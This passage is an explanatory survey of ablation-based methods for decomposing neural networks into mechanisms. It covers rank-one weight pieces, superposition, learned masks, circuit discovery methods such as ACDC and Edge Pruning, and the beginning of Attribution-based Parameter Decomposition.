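# Ablation-based methods for decomposing neural networks into mechanisms

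## What it means to decompose a network by ablation

Ablation-based decomposition methods divide a trained neural network, called the target model, into pieces. They then ablate (remove or weaken) some of the pieces while the network processes an input, and compare the new output with the original. If the output stays the same, the network evidently did not use the ablated pieces on that input. By repeating the test over many inputs, researchers hope to find the network's mechanisms, which are parts of its computation that each do one job and matter on some inputs but not on others.

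Ablation-based decomposition methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. These computations come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good but doesn't reveal what the numbers do. A researcher who wants to study the network part by part first has to decide where one part ends and the next begins.

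### Weights, activations and the obvious parts

A network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. The numbers each layer computes are called activations, and they depend on the input. The weights, or parameters, are set during training and are the same for every input, and most of them are entries in matrices. A typical layer multiplies its incoming activations by a weight matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

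A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its layers contain attention blocks and MLP blocks. Attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel. MLP blocks process each token's activations separately, and their hidden units are called neurons.

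The mechanisms a network learns in training need not match its neurons, attention heads or layers, although these are the obvious candidates because the architecture already separates them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that mechanisms generally do not line up with these divisions. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Similarly, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that in the attention layers of a small language model, the pieces with recognisable roles typically spanned several heads.

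The usual explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is superposition, the idea that a network can store or compute more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image model, and Cammarata blames that model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

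Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a related result for language models by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the biblical Gospel writer and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neurons may well be easier to interpret than the older view allowed and still be too small to count as whole mechanisms.

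### Rank-one pieces

The alternative is to look for pieces that the architecture does not mark out. For a weight matrix, the simplest such piece is a rank-one matrix, which is the outer product of two vectors, u and v. Given an input x, it computes the dot product v·x, which measures how much of the direction v the input contains, and outputs u multiplied by that number. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v as determining what the piece reads from its input and u as determining what it writes for later layers.

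If v = (½, ½) and u = (4, 3), the input (1, 1) has dot product 1 with v, so the piece outputs (4, 3). The input (1, −1) has dot product 0 with v, so the piece outputs (0, 0) whatever u is.

Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Textbook factorisations such as the singular value decomposition give one such sum, with at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. Superposition requires more pieces than this, as in a network that compresses three inputs into two hidden activations and then reconstructs them. Its matrix has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. The network multiplies the input by this matrix, then by its transpose, and applies ReLU.

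The input (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0) in the hidden layer and (1, −0.5, −0.5) after the second multiplication. The −0.5s are interference from the overlapping arrows. ReLU sets them to zero, so the output matches the input. If the first two inputs are both on, the network returns 0.5 for each instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only when inputs are rarely on together. The natural description of this matrix has three pieces, one for each column. A singular value decomposition gives only two, the rank of the matrix, so a method must be allowed more pieces than the rank to find all three.

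### The shared premise

All the methods assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input, so removing the unused ones should not change the output on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, and point out that if it were false, the network would not be modular and nobody could separate it into functional parts.

A piece of the weights may go unused because it reads a direction that the current activations do not contain, as with (1, −1) above. It may also feed a ReLU neuron whose input is negative, so that the neuron outputs zero with or without it. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the interpretability company's 2026 work, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt where that fact is irrelevant, one should be able to remove it from the weights without losing anything. Braun and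 colleagues argue that even knowledge spread across many neurons in several layers corresponds to a single vector in parameter space, where each vector is a list of values for all the network's weights.

Some evidence at the level of neurons supports the premise. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token and set the others to zero. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few chosen blocks called experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by just 2.9%.

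inneratom-ai then held that 2.9% fixed as a budget and tested 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. So the premise holds approximately, if one accepts a small loss of accuracy. It does not promise short explanations, since a small share of a large model is still a great many neurons.

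### A two-input example

The smallest useful case is a network with two inputs, two outputs and no nonlinearity. Its weight matrix has columns (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the output is the first input times (3, 1) plus the second input times (1, 2). We can split the matrix into two pieces, each of which keeps one column and replaces the other with zeros. Both pieces are rank one, and they add up to the full matrix.

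| Input | Full output | Without column 1 | Without column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

On (1, 0) the second column can go, and on (0, 1) the first can. On (1, 1) neither can.

Ablation can also be partial. A mask is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a piece, so 1 keeps the piece, 0 removes it, and 0.5 halves it. For the input (1, 0), the output is (3, 1) for any value of the second column's mask. For the input (1, 1), setting that mask to 0.5 changes the output from (4, 3) to (3.5, 2).

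The matrix can also be split by rows, so that each piece produces one of the two output numbers. These pieces are also rank one and add up to the original weights. But the network needs both of them on all three inputs, because removing either row sets one output number to zero. Suppose that nine inputs in ten have only one number switched on and the rest have both. The column split then needs 1.1 pieces per input on average and the row split needs 2, so the column split does better on an ablation test. This result depends on the data as well as the weights, because if both numbers were always on, each split would need two pieces and the test could not distinguish them.

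### Five choices that every method makes

The example settled several matters silently that a real method has to decide.

1. What the pieces are. They may be parts that the network already has, such as neurons, heads or individual weights. They may instead be new pieces that the method learns. A parameter component is a vector as large as the whole set of weights, and all the components together add up to those weights. A subcomponent is smaller, a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix.
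2. What removal means. For a piece of the weights, it means multiplying by a mask below 1. For an activation, the researcher has to choose a substitute, which might be zero, an average over many inputs or the value from some other input. Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage of working on weights that no such choice arises.
3. How the method picks the pieces that an input needs. Trying every subset is hopeless, since 40 pieces already have more than a trillion subsets. Some methods learn the masks directly. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) estimates each piece's influence and keeps the top few. Its successors train a second network to predict each piece's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that tells how far the piece must stay in place on a given input.
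4. Which removals the method tests. It can delete all the supposedly unneeded pieces together. It can also ablate them by random amounts, as Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) does, or search for the most damaging amounts, as Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) does.
5. What the method rewards besides a matching output. A method that rewarded only the match could simply remove nothing.

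A method needs a reconstruction loss to measure how far the ablated model's output is from the target model's. For networks that output plain numbers, this can be the average squared difference. For language models, which output probabilities, it is commonly the KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the target model's probability to the ablated model's for each possible token, multiply it by the target model's probability, and add up the results over all tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical.

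Suppose the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.8 and "his" 0.2. If the ablated model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). If it gives "her" 0.01 and "his" 0.99, the divergence is about 3.2, because it assigns very little probability to the word the target model considers most likely.

### Four demands on a decomposition

Matching outputs leaves far too many decompositions standing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ask for four properties:

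- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on each input, the network needs as few pieces as possible.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: any set of pieces that includes the needed ones reproduces the output, whichever of the others are present.
- Simplicity: each piece contains as little computation as possible.

The 2025 papers listed three of these and called parameter faithfulness simply "faithfulness". They did not list mechanistic faithfulness separately, but Braun and colleagues already described a strict sense of "inactive" that amounts to it, in which one should be able to ablate the inactive pieces partly or wholly, in any combination.

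None of the demands is very useful on its own. A list of the network's single weights is parameter-faithful, because they add up exactly to the original network, but so is any random set of pieces with one more that makes up the difference. Simplicity alone favours pieces that consist entirely of zeros. A method can satisfy mechanistic faithfulness by marking every piece as fully important on every input, since it then never has to ablate anything and the output never changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had to close this loophole.

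Treating the whole network as one piece is useless as a decomposition, but it scores best on minimality because every input needs exactly one piece, compared with 1.1 for the column split above. It is also parameter-faithful, and it is mechanistically faithful because there is nothing else to remove, so simplicity is the only criterion that rules it out.

The need for mechanistic faithfulness is less obvious, because a decomposition can satisfy the other three demands, pass a test that removes all unneeded pieces together, and still be spurious. For example, in the two-input network, we can keep the two columns as pieces and add the rank-one piece from earlier, which reads (½, ½) and writes (4, 3), along with its exact negative as a filler. The two additions cancel, so the four pieces still add up to the original weights, and all four are rank one.

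On (1, 1), the made-up piece alone now gives the right answer, (4, 3). The first column is enough on (1, 0), and the second is enough on (0, 1). The made-up piece only stores the output for (1, 1) and has nothing to do with how the network computes its output. Yet this decomposition looks better than the split into columns, because the network seems to need only one piece on every input.

Testing other combinations of pieces reveals the problem. On the input (1, 1), keeping the made-up piece and restoring the first column gives (7, 4). On (1, 0), restoring the made-up piece without its filler gives (5, 2.5). Under the strict rule, both the made-up piece and the filler count as needed on all three inputs, which raises the totals to three, three and four pieces. The column split needs only one, one and two, so it is now the more minimal decomposition.

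The same trick works on a network of any size. Braun and colleagues and, in the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues both describe versions of it, the latter with one made-up piece for every training input, so that the decomposition becomes a giant lookup table that would fail on anything new. They also give a practical reason for the strict demand. If the pieces needed on one input do not change the output on another, a researcher can explain the two inputs separately and then merge the explanations. Columns 1 and 2 allow this because together they still give the right output on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the made-up piece does not.

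Simplicity is the least settled of the four demands. Rank is an imperfect proxy for it. If both columns of the example were (3, 1), the whole matrix would have rank one, and rank would give no reason to split it even if the two inputs stood for unrelated things that never occurred together. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. The demands can also conflict, as Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2025, so each method has to weight them and look for the best compromise. Different weights may give a different decomposition.

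### Whether there is one right answer

Searching for "the" mechanisms of a network assumes that it has them. Researchers can check this in toy networks, where they know what each part should do and can compare a method's pieces with it. They don't have this knowledge for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Braun and colleagues add that even if a network has a unique set of mechanisms, these methods can recover it only if the mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. They call this assumption parameter linearity and treat whether it holds in real models as an empirical question.

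*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. The researchers trained networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many error-free circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurons and connections that reproduce its behaviour. A given circuit also allowed several incompatible readings of what its neurons computed. When they instead started with proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm fitted perfectly, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

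Méloux and colleagues test a circuit by running it alone, with the rest of the network removed. This is the lenient kind of ablation, which the made-up piece above also passed. Requiring mechanistic faithfulness would rule out some of the rival circuits, perhaps most of them, but the experiment doesn't show how many would remain. They also question whether uniqueness is necessary. If the goal is to predict or control a network's behaviour, any explanation that does so reliably is enough, even if others would work equally well. Someone who wants to know how the network really works has more reason to worry about the rivals, and needs stricter criteria to choose among them.

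## Masks learned over a network's existing parts

The older ablation methods take the parts that the architecture already provides, such as single weights, neurons, attention heads or the connections between them, and search for a small subset that can do a task without the rest. A researcher chooses the task in advance, for example adding two numbers, and gathers inputs that require it. The search then returns one mask for the whole task, whereas causal importance can differ from input to input.

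### Learning a mask over weights

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, avoids a search through every subset of the weights by changing numbers in small steps that lower a loss. A mask value that must be 0 or 1 allows no small steps, so researchers instead learn a number for each weight that sets the probability of keeping it. The weights themselves stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only the new numbers, to minimise

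*average task loss of the masked network + λ × expected share of weights kept*

The constant λ controls how strongly the training loss penalizes keeping weights. If λ is 1, removing another 10% of the weights lowers the total loss as long as the task loss rises by less than 0.1.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start training the mask with a 90% chance of keeping each weight.

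1. Draw a random mask of zeros and ones, using the current probabilities.
2. Run the network with the masked weights and compute the task loss.
3. Compute the gradient as if each mask value had been a smooth number between 0 and 1, and adjust the probabilities accordingly.
4. Push all the probabilities down slightly, which is the effect of the penalty.

At the end, the method keeps the weights whose probability exceeds one half. The second step uses only zeros and ones because a fractional mask would rescale weights, and the rescaled network might compute something the original never did.

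Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, allow masks to be fractions during training. They draw a random number between 0 and 1, stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With one common setting and no preference for 0 or 1, the mask is exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 equally often, and a fraction otherwise. As training goes on, most masks move towards 0 or 1, and a threshold sets the rest to one or the other. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this objective.

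Csordás and colleagues used their masks to test whether a network that needs the same operation twice learns it only once. They trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d (modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each. With a mask trained on the first sum, the networks got 100% of first sums right but only 1% of second sums, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then inverted the mask, so that it removed the weights it had kept and kept those it had removed. A simple feedforward network still got 94% of second sums right, but only 20% of first sums. An LSTM, a network that processes its input in several time steps, got 100% of second sums right and 2% of first sums. The networks had evidently learned addition twice, in largely separate weights.

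In a companion experiment, one network learned to add and to multiply through the same inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues found that the two operations shared weights mainly in the first and last layers, and that multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. They concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

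The inverted mask makes this good evidence because it shows what stops working when the chosen weights are removed. A mask's success at its task is weaker evidence on its own, since choosing among millions of weights is itself a way of learning. Cao and colleagues checked for this with BERT, an early language model, by also training masks on copies whose weights they had reset to random values. At labelling the grammatical relations between words, the masked BERT scored 86.9%, against 76.7% for the usual method of training a small extra network on BERT's activations. The masks still reached 54.3% with BERT's layers reset, and 39.8% with its word representations reset as well. At labelling parts of speech, an easier task, the masks scored 93.4% on the trained BERT, 87.5% with the layers reset, and 71.5% with the word representations reset too. So a good part of their success on the easier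 task did not depend on anything BERT had learned, though some of it may come from the output layer, which was trained along with the masks.

### Searching for circuits

A weight mask for a large model is hard to interpret, so most work on language models uses coarser parts than individual weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind these models, every attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, and all later heads and blocks take their input from that total. Each head or block therefore has a connection, or edge, to every later one, and researchers look for a circuit among these edges.

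Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that others had carried out by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs pairs of prompts, an original and a corrupted version in which the task is absent or has a different answer. It begins at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal from the original prompt with the signal from the corrupted one, and deletes the edge for good if

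*KL(full model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ circuit with it) < τ*

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. The search is greedy, since ACDC never reconsiders an edge it has deleted.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit contained all five component types they had described.

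Testing edges one at a time has drawbacks. The order of the tests affected the result in one task. An edge can look unimportant because a backup mechanism compensates when it is removed. ACDC also tended to miss heads that lower the score of the correct answer, even though these heads are part of how the model behaves.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, brought back learned masks, with one mask z for every edge. A component's input becomes the sum, over all earlier components, of

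*z × (signal on the original prompt) + (1 − z) × (signal on the corrupted prompt)*

so that an edge with z = 0.5 carries an even mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

*KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²*

where s is the share of edges removed and t is a target that rises during training. The method increases λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as s lags behind t. The masks are of the same stretched and cut-off kind that Cao and colleagues used, and a threshold turns them into zeros and ones at the end.

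Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges. The third method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples |
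|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 |

Giving the two names equal probability would produce a KL divergence of 0.69, and at this size only the Edge Pruning circuit did better. On a task with a single sentence template, ACDC and EAP came much closer.

Edge Pruning also scales to larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated 79.25% of the expressions correctly, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, against 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which alone reached 72.5% accuracy on the instruction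 prompts.

The circuits match the full model slightly less well than their accuracy suggests, giving the same answer on only 90% and 91% of the questions. A thousand edges are also too many to interpret, and the researchers explained only a small region of one circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit whose output perfectly matches the model's can misrepresent the model's computation. Masks found this way can omit most of that computation.

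### What replaces a removed activation

The value that replaces a removed activation matters because later layers still take it as input. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 over the dataset, and is 11 on the original prompt and 9 on the corrupted one. A later unit subtracts 8 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 3 on the original prompt.

| Replacement for the neuron | Value | Later unit's output |
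|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the dataset | 10 | 2 |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | 9 | 1 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with zero makes the neuron look essential, although most of that activation is a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Replacing it with its average preserves the constant, but the average may be a value that never occurs in practice, or one that never occurs together with the rest of the activations. The neuron's activation on the corrupted prompt is a value the network actually produces. A fourth option, proposed by Li and Janson, is a constant optimised to do the least damage over the dataset.

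The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which circuit is found. If the corrupted prompt differs from the original in only one name, components outside the circuit still supply everything the two prompts share, including grammar and the fact that a name should come next. The circuit doesn't have to compute any of this, so the result is a circuit for choosing between two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept this in *MIB* and remark that the choice of corrupted input largely defines the task.

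Replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from a corrupted prompt can change the results greatly. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges of a published circuit from all the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing usually scores 0.5. For indirect object identification, ACDC scored 0.869 with corrupted-prompt activations and 0.539 with zeros. On the greater-than task, their adaptation of Cao and colleagues' masks scored 0.806 with corrupted-prompt activations and 0.163 with zeros. Zeros worked better on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where ACDC recovered the exact circuits with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations.

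Mueller and colleagues compared three replacements for ablated activations in language models. Circuits found with activations from corrupted prompts did better than those found with averages or optimised constants, which were about equally good. With EAP on GPT-2 Small, the errors were 0.03 for corrupted prompts, 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimised constants. They note that this was to be expected, because their test of the finished circuits also uses corrupted-prompt activations. The comparison is fairer on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the edges directly. There, corrupted prompts scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimised constants (higher is better). These differences are small, and the results give no reason to think that any one replacement is best in general.

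*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces a unit with either a constant or an affine function of the remaining units, meaning a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. For example, if neuron 3 is always close to 2 × neuron 1 + 1, one can delete neuron 3 and adjust the next layer to use neuron 1 instead. Where the next layer gave neuron 3 a weight of 0.5, neuron 1's weight increases by 1 and the constant term by 0.5. The result is an ordinary, smaller network.

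In practice, the affine version did badly when Asiaee tested it on the last block of DeiT-Tiny, an image model with 84.6% accuracy on 100 classes. With affine replacements, removing a quarter to three quarters of the block's hidden units cut accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%. Some of the constant replacements kept it above 83%, even for units picked at random. Asiaee suggests that the affine functions overfit the small sample used to choose them. Ten more rounds of training brought every method back to within 0.7 points of the original accuracy, so the final scores are of little use for judging which units mattered.

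In the example, the replacement works whenever neuron 3 can be predicted from neuron 1, even if the output depends heavily on neuron 3. Success would therefore show that neuron 3 is redundant, whereas ordinary ablation aims to show that the network does not use it.

### Where these methods stand

MIB, the 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit-finding methods on four language models. It subtracts a circuit's score for the corrupted prompt's answer from its score for the correct answer, then rescales the difference so that 0 is the result with every edge replaced and 1 is the full model's result. If the difference is 4 for the full model, −4 with every edge replaced, and 2 for the circuit, the rescaled value is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Circuit researchers call this value faithfulness, but it is less demanding than mechanistic faithfulness because it tests only one combination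 of ablations, the removal of everything outside the circuit. A method's error is the average distance of its circuits' faithfulness from 1, taken over many circuit sizes. Random circuits have an error of about 0.7.

The best method on average was EAP-IG-inputs, a refinement of EAP that repeats the gradient estimate at several points between the two prompts. A learned mask matched its error of 0.03 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B the mask's error was 0.20, against 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs. Learning a mask also took too much memory for the larger models. *MIB* did not include Edge Pruning, but a follow-up competition did. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores instead of from scratch. This alone helped little, with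 an error of 0.07 on the same multiple-choice questions. Averaging the result with those of three attribution methods reduced the error to 0.04. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (mid-2026) still names EAP-IG-inputs as the best performer on MIB.

Two papers from 2026 question whether such scores pick out the right circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used ten methods to rank the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, deleted 30% of the model according to each ranking, and tested it on yes-or-no questions. The better a method's circuits had scored when activations from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit, the worse the model tended to do after real deletion (a rank correlation of −0.78). EAP-IG's ranking left the model with 57% of its original accuracy, or about 43% correct, which is worse than chance. The result covers only one model and one task, and a circuit for a task is not necessarily a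 good guide to compression. Still, if the parts outside a circuit were unused, deleting them should do less harm.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with better scores also behave better. They made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping some edges of a published circuit for others. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts, and on another set they counted how often it gave the full model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a correct completion. On the greater-than task, the circuit with the better KL score behaved worse in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

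The comparison is somewhat biased towards replacing activations with those from other prompts, because the behaviour test always used that replacement. KL divergence and answer counts can also disagree without indicating a real problem, for example when a tiny change in probability flips an answer. But reversals still occurred when both tests used the same kind of replacement. Among circuits produced by ACDC, EAP and two other methods, the score ranked the two circuits in the wrong order in 13% to 24% of pairs.

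Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the changed context in which the remaining parts operate. When they restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 persistent reversals disappeared. The evaluation of a circuit therefore depended on which of the supposedly irrelevant signals were present. Mechanistic faithfulness rules out this dependence, but it is not part of either ACDC's or Edge Pruning's objective.

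### Whether the circuits are unique

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues found many error-free circuits in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Language models are too large for that, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits had nearly the same size and KL divergence. Their overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was generally between 0.5 and 0.7. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 1,000 edges share 750.

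Whether this counts as non-uniqueness depends on the definition. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones both stay within a small tolerance of the full model's performance. Adding one useless edge to a circuit is enough to satisfy this definition, so the paper also defines a strong form, in which the two circuits have little overlap. The 12 runs meet only the weaker definition. They suggest a common core with interchangeable additions, and Bhaskar and colleagues likewise suspect that some components are vital and others redundant. If so, a single run is not enough to identify which edges belong to the core.

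### Whether existing parts are good units

A mask can only keep or remove parts that the architecture already separates. Suppose a layer doubles each of its two inputs, so its weight matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the only inputs it ever receives are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both non-zero weights are necessary on both inputs, so a mask over weights or neurons can't remove either of them. But the matrix is also the sum of two rank-one pieces. One multiplies (2, 2) by the input's dot product with (½, ½), and the other multiplies (2, −2) by the input's dot product with (½, −½). For each input, one piece produces the whole output and the other produces zero. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the single weights would be the better pieces. Which decomposition is better therefore depends on the directions of real activations, which have to be determined empirically.

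Bushnaq and colleagues learn new pieces because they think a network's existing ones often fail to match single computations. Csordás and colleagues had earlier masked weights instead of neurons because they saw a neuron as more like a wire than a module. Two functions can send signals through the same neuron while using different weights to compute them.

Findings from late 2026 weaken the case against neurons. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, and Shone and Dunlap's result for language models suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title, and adds that MIB's circuits consist of parts much larger than neurons.

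Mueller and colleagues found evidence for each side in a second part of their benchmark, which tests how well methods locate an intermediate result in a model, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They copy part of an activation vector from one prompt to another and count how often the answer changes as it should. For Gemma-2 2B on school science questions, a learned mask over the vector's existing entries succeeded 63% of the time, averaged over layers. A mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to re-express activations as a few active features out of many, did worse, at 54%. But directions trained specifically for this task, without regard to the existing entries, reached 76%. These entries belong to the running total between layers, not to the MLP neurons that Cammarata and others studied, so the result bears on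 the neuron dispute only indirectly.

The neuron findings give masks over neurons better support than they had in 2020, but they don't do the same for masks over the attention heads and MLP blocks that circuit methods commonly use. In tests on language models, ACDC and Edge Pruning treated a whole MLP block as one part, although a block contains thousands of neurons with different jobs. For attention heads, the evidence still suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit, since the attention pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret mostly spanned several heads.

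## Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the first ablation method to learn how to split a network's weights into components. It learns these components from a trained network and its ordinary inputs, and estimates which few matter on each input. Unlike a circuit search, it doesn't need a task chosen in advance.

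The team had previously worked on sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations. In *41* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, co-author Lee Sharkey said they had noticed conceptual and practical problems with that approach. Activations are the results of a network's computations, and the team wanted to decompose the computations themselves.

### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

A network's weights form a vector in parameter space. Training updates this vector, so it encodes everything the network learns. Braun and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in the same space. A mechanism should be a vector that does part of what the network does, while the network's full vector does all of it and the zero vector does none.

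Such a vector can span several neurons, heads or layers, and it doesn't have to be rank one. Sharkey gives the example of the days of the week, which language models arrange in order around a circle. A two-dimensional component describes operations on that circle more briefly than seven separate directions do.

Components can also overlap in ways that masks can't reproduce. In the previous section's layer that doubles both of its inputs, the weights connecting each input to the other's output are 0. Those weights are 1 in one of the layer's two rank-one pieces and −1 in the other, so they cancel when the pieces are added.

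The method assumes parameter linearity, meaning that mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues note that the existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition combine mechanisms this way, up to a small error. That makes the assumption plausible for trained networks, but they may work differently from these constructions.

### One training step

APD starts from random components and repeats the following steps:

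1. Run the target network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Rank the attributions across the whole batch and select the largest, so that the average number per input is k.
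4. For each input, add up only its selected components and run the network with that sum as its weights.
5. Adjust the components to reduce three losses, which measure faithfulness, minimality and simplicity.

Because APD selects components across the whole batch, some inputs can have more components than others, and k need not be a whole number. With k = 1.28 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, APD selects 2,621 components in total.

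The attribution of component Pᵢ on an input x is

*Aᵢ(x) = √[ (1/d) × Σₒ (gₒ · Pᵢ)² ]*

where gₒ is the gradient of output o with respect to all the weights, and d is the number of outputs. The dot product gₒ · Pᵢ estimates how much output o would change if one removed the component, assuming that the output keeps changing at its current rate all the way. The rest of the formula takes a root mean square over the outputs.

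In the two-input network from the first section, removing the first column on the input (1, 0) subtracts (3, 1) from the output. That column's attribution is √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.2, and the second column's is 0. On (1, 1), the attributions are 2.2 and 1.6. These estimates are exact because the network is linear, but they are approximations in networks with ReLU or attention.

Adjusting the selected components to match the target network's output tends to increase their influence on that input. This makes them more likely to be selected for similar inputs later, so each component gradually specialises.

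### The three losses

The faithfulness loss keeps the components' sum close to the original weights θ:

*Σ over all weights of (θ − Σᵢ Pᵢ)²*

The minimality loss compares the target network's output with the output from the selected components alone:

*D( f(x, θ), f(x, sum of the selected components) )*

Here f is the network and D is a measure of difference, such as squared error or KL divergence. The loss measures how well a fixed average number of components reproduces the output. Despite its name, it doesn't count components; the researcher sets their average number by choosing k.

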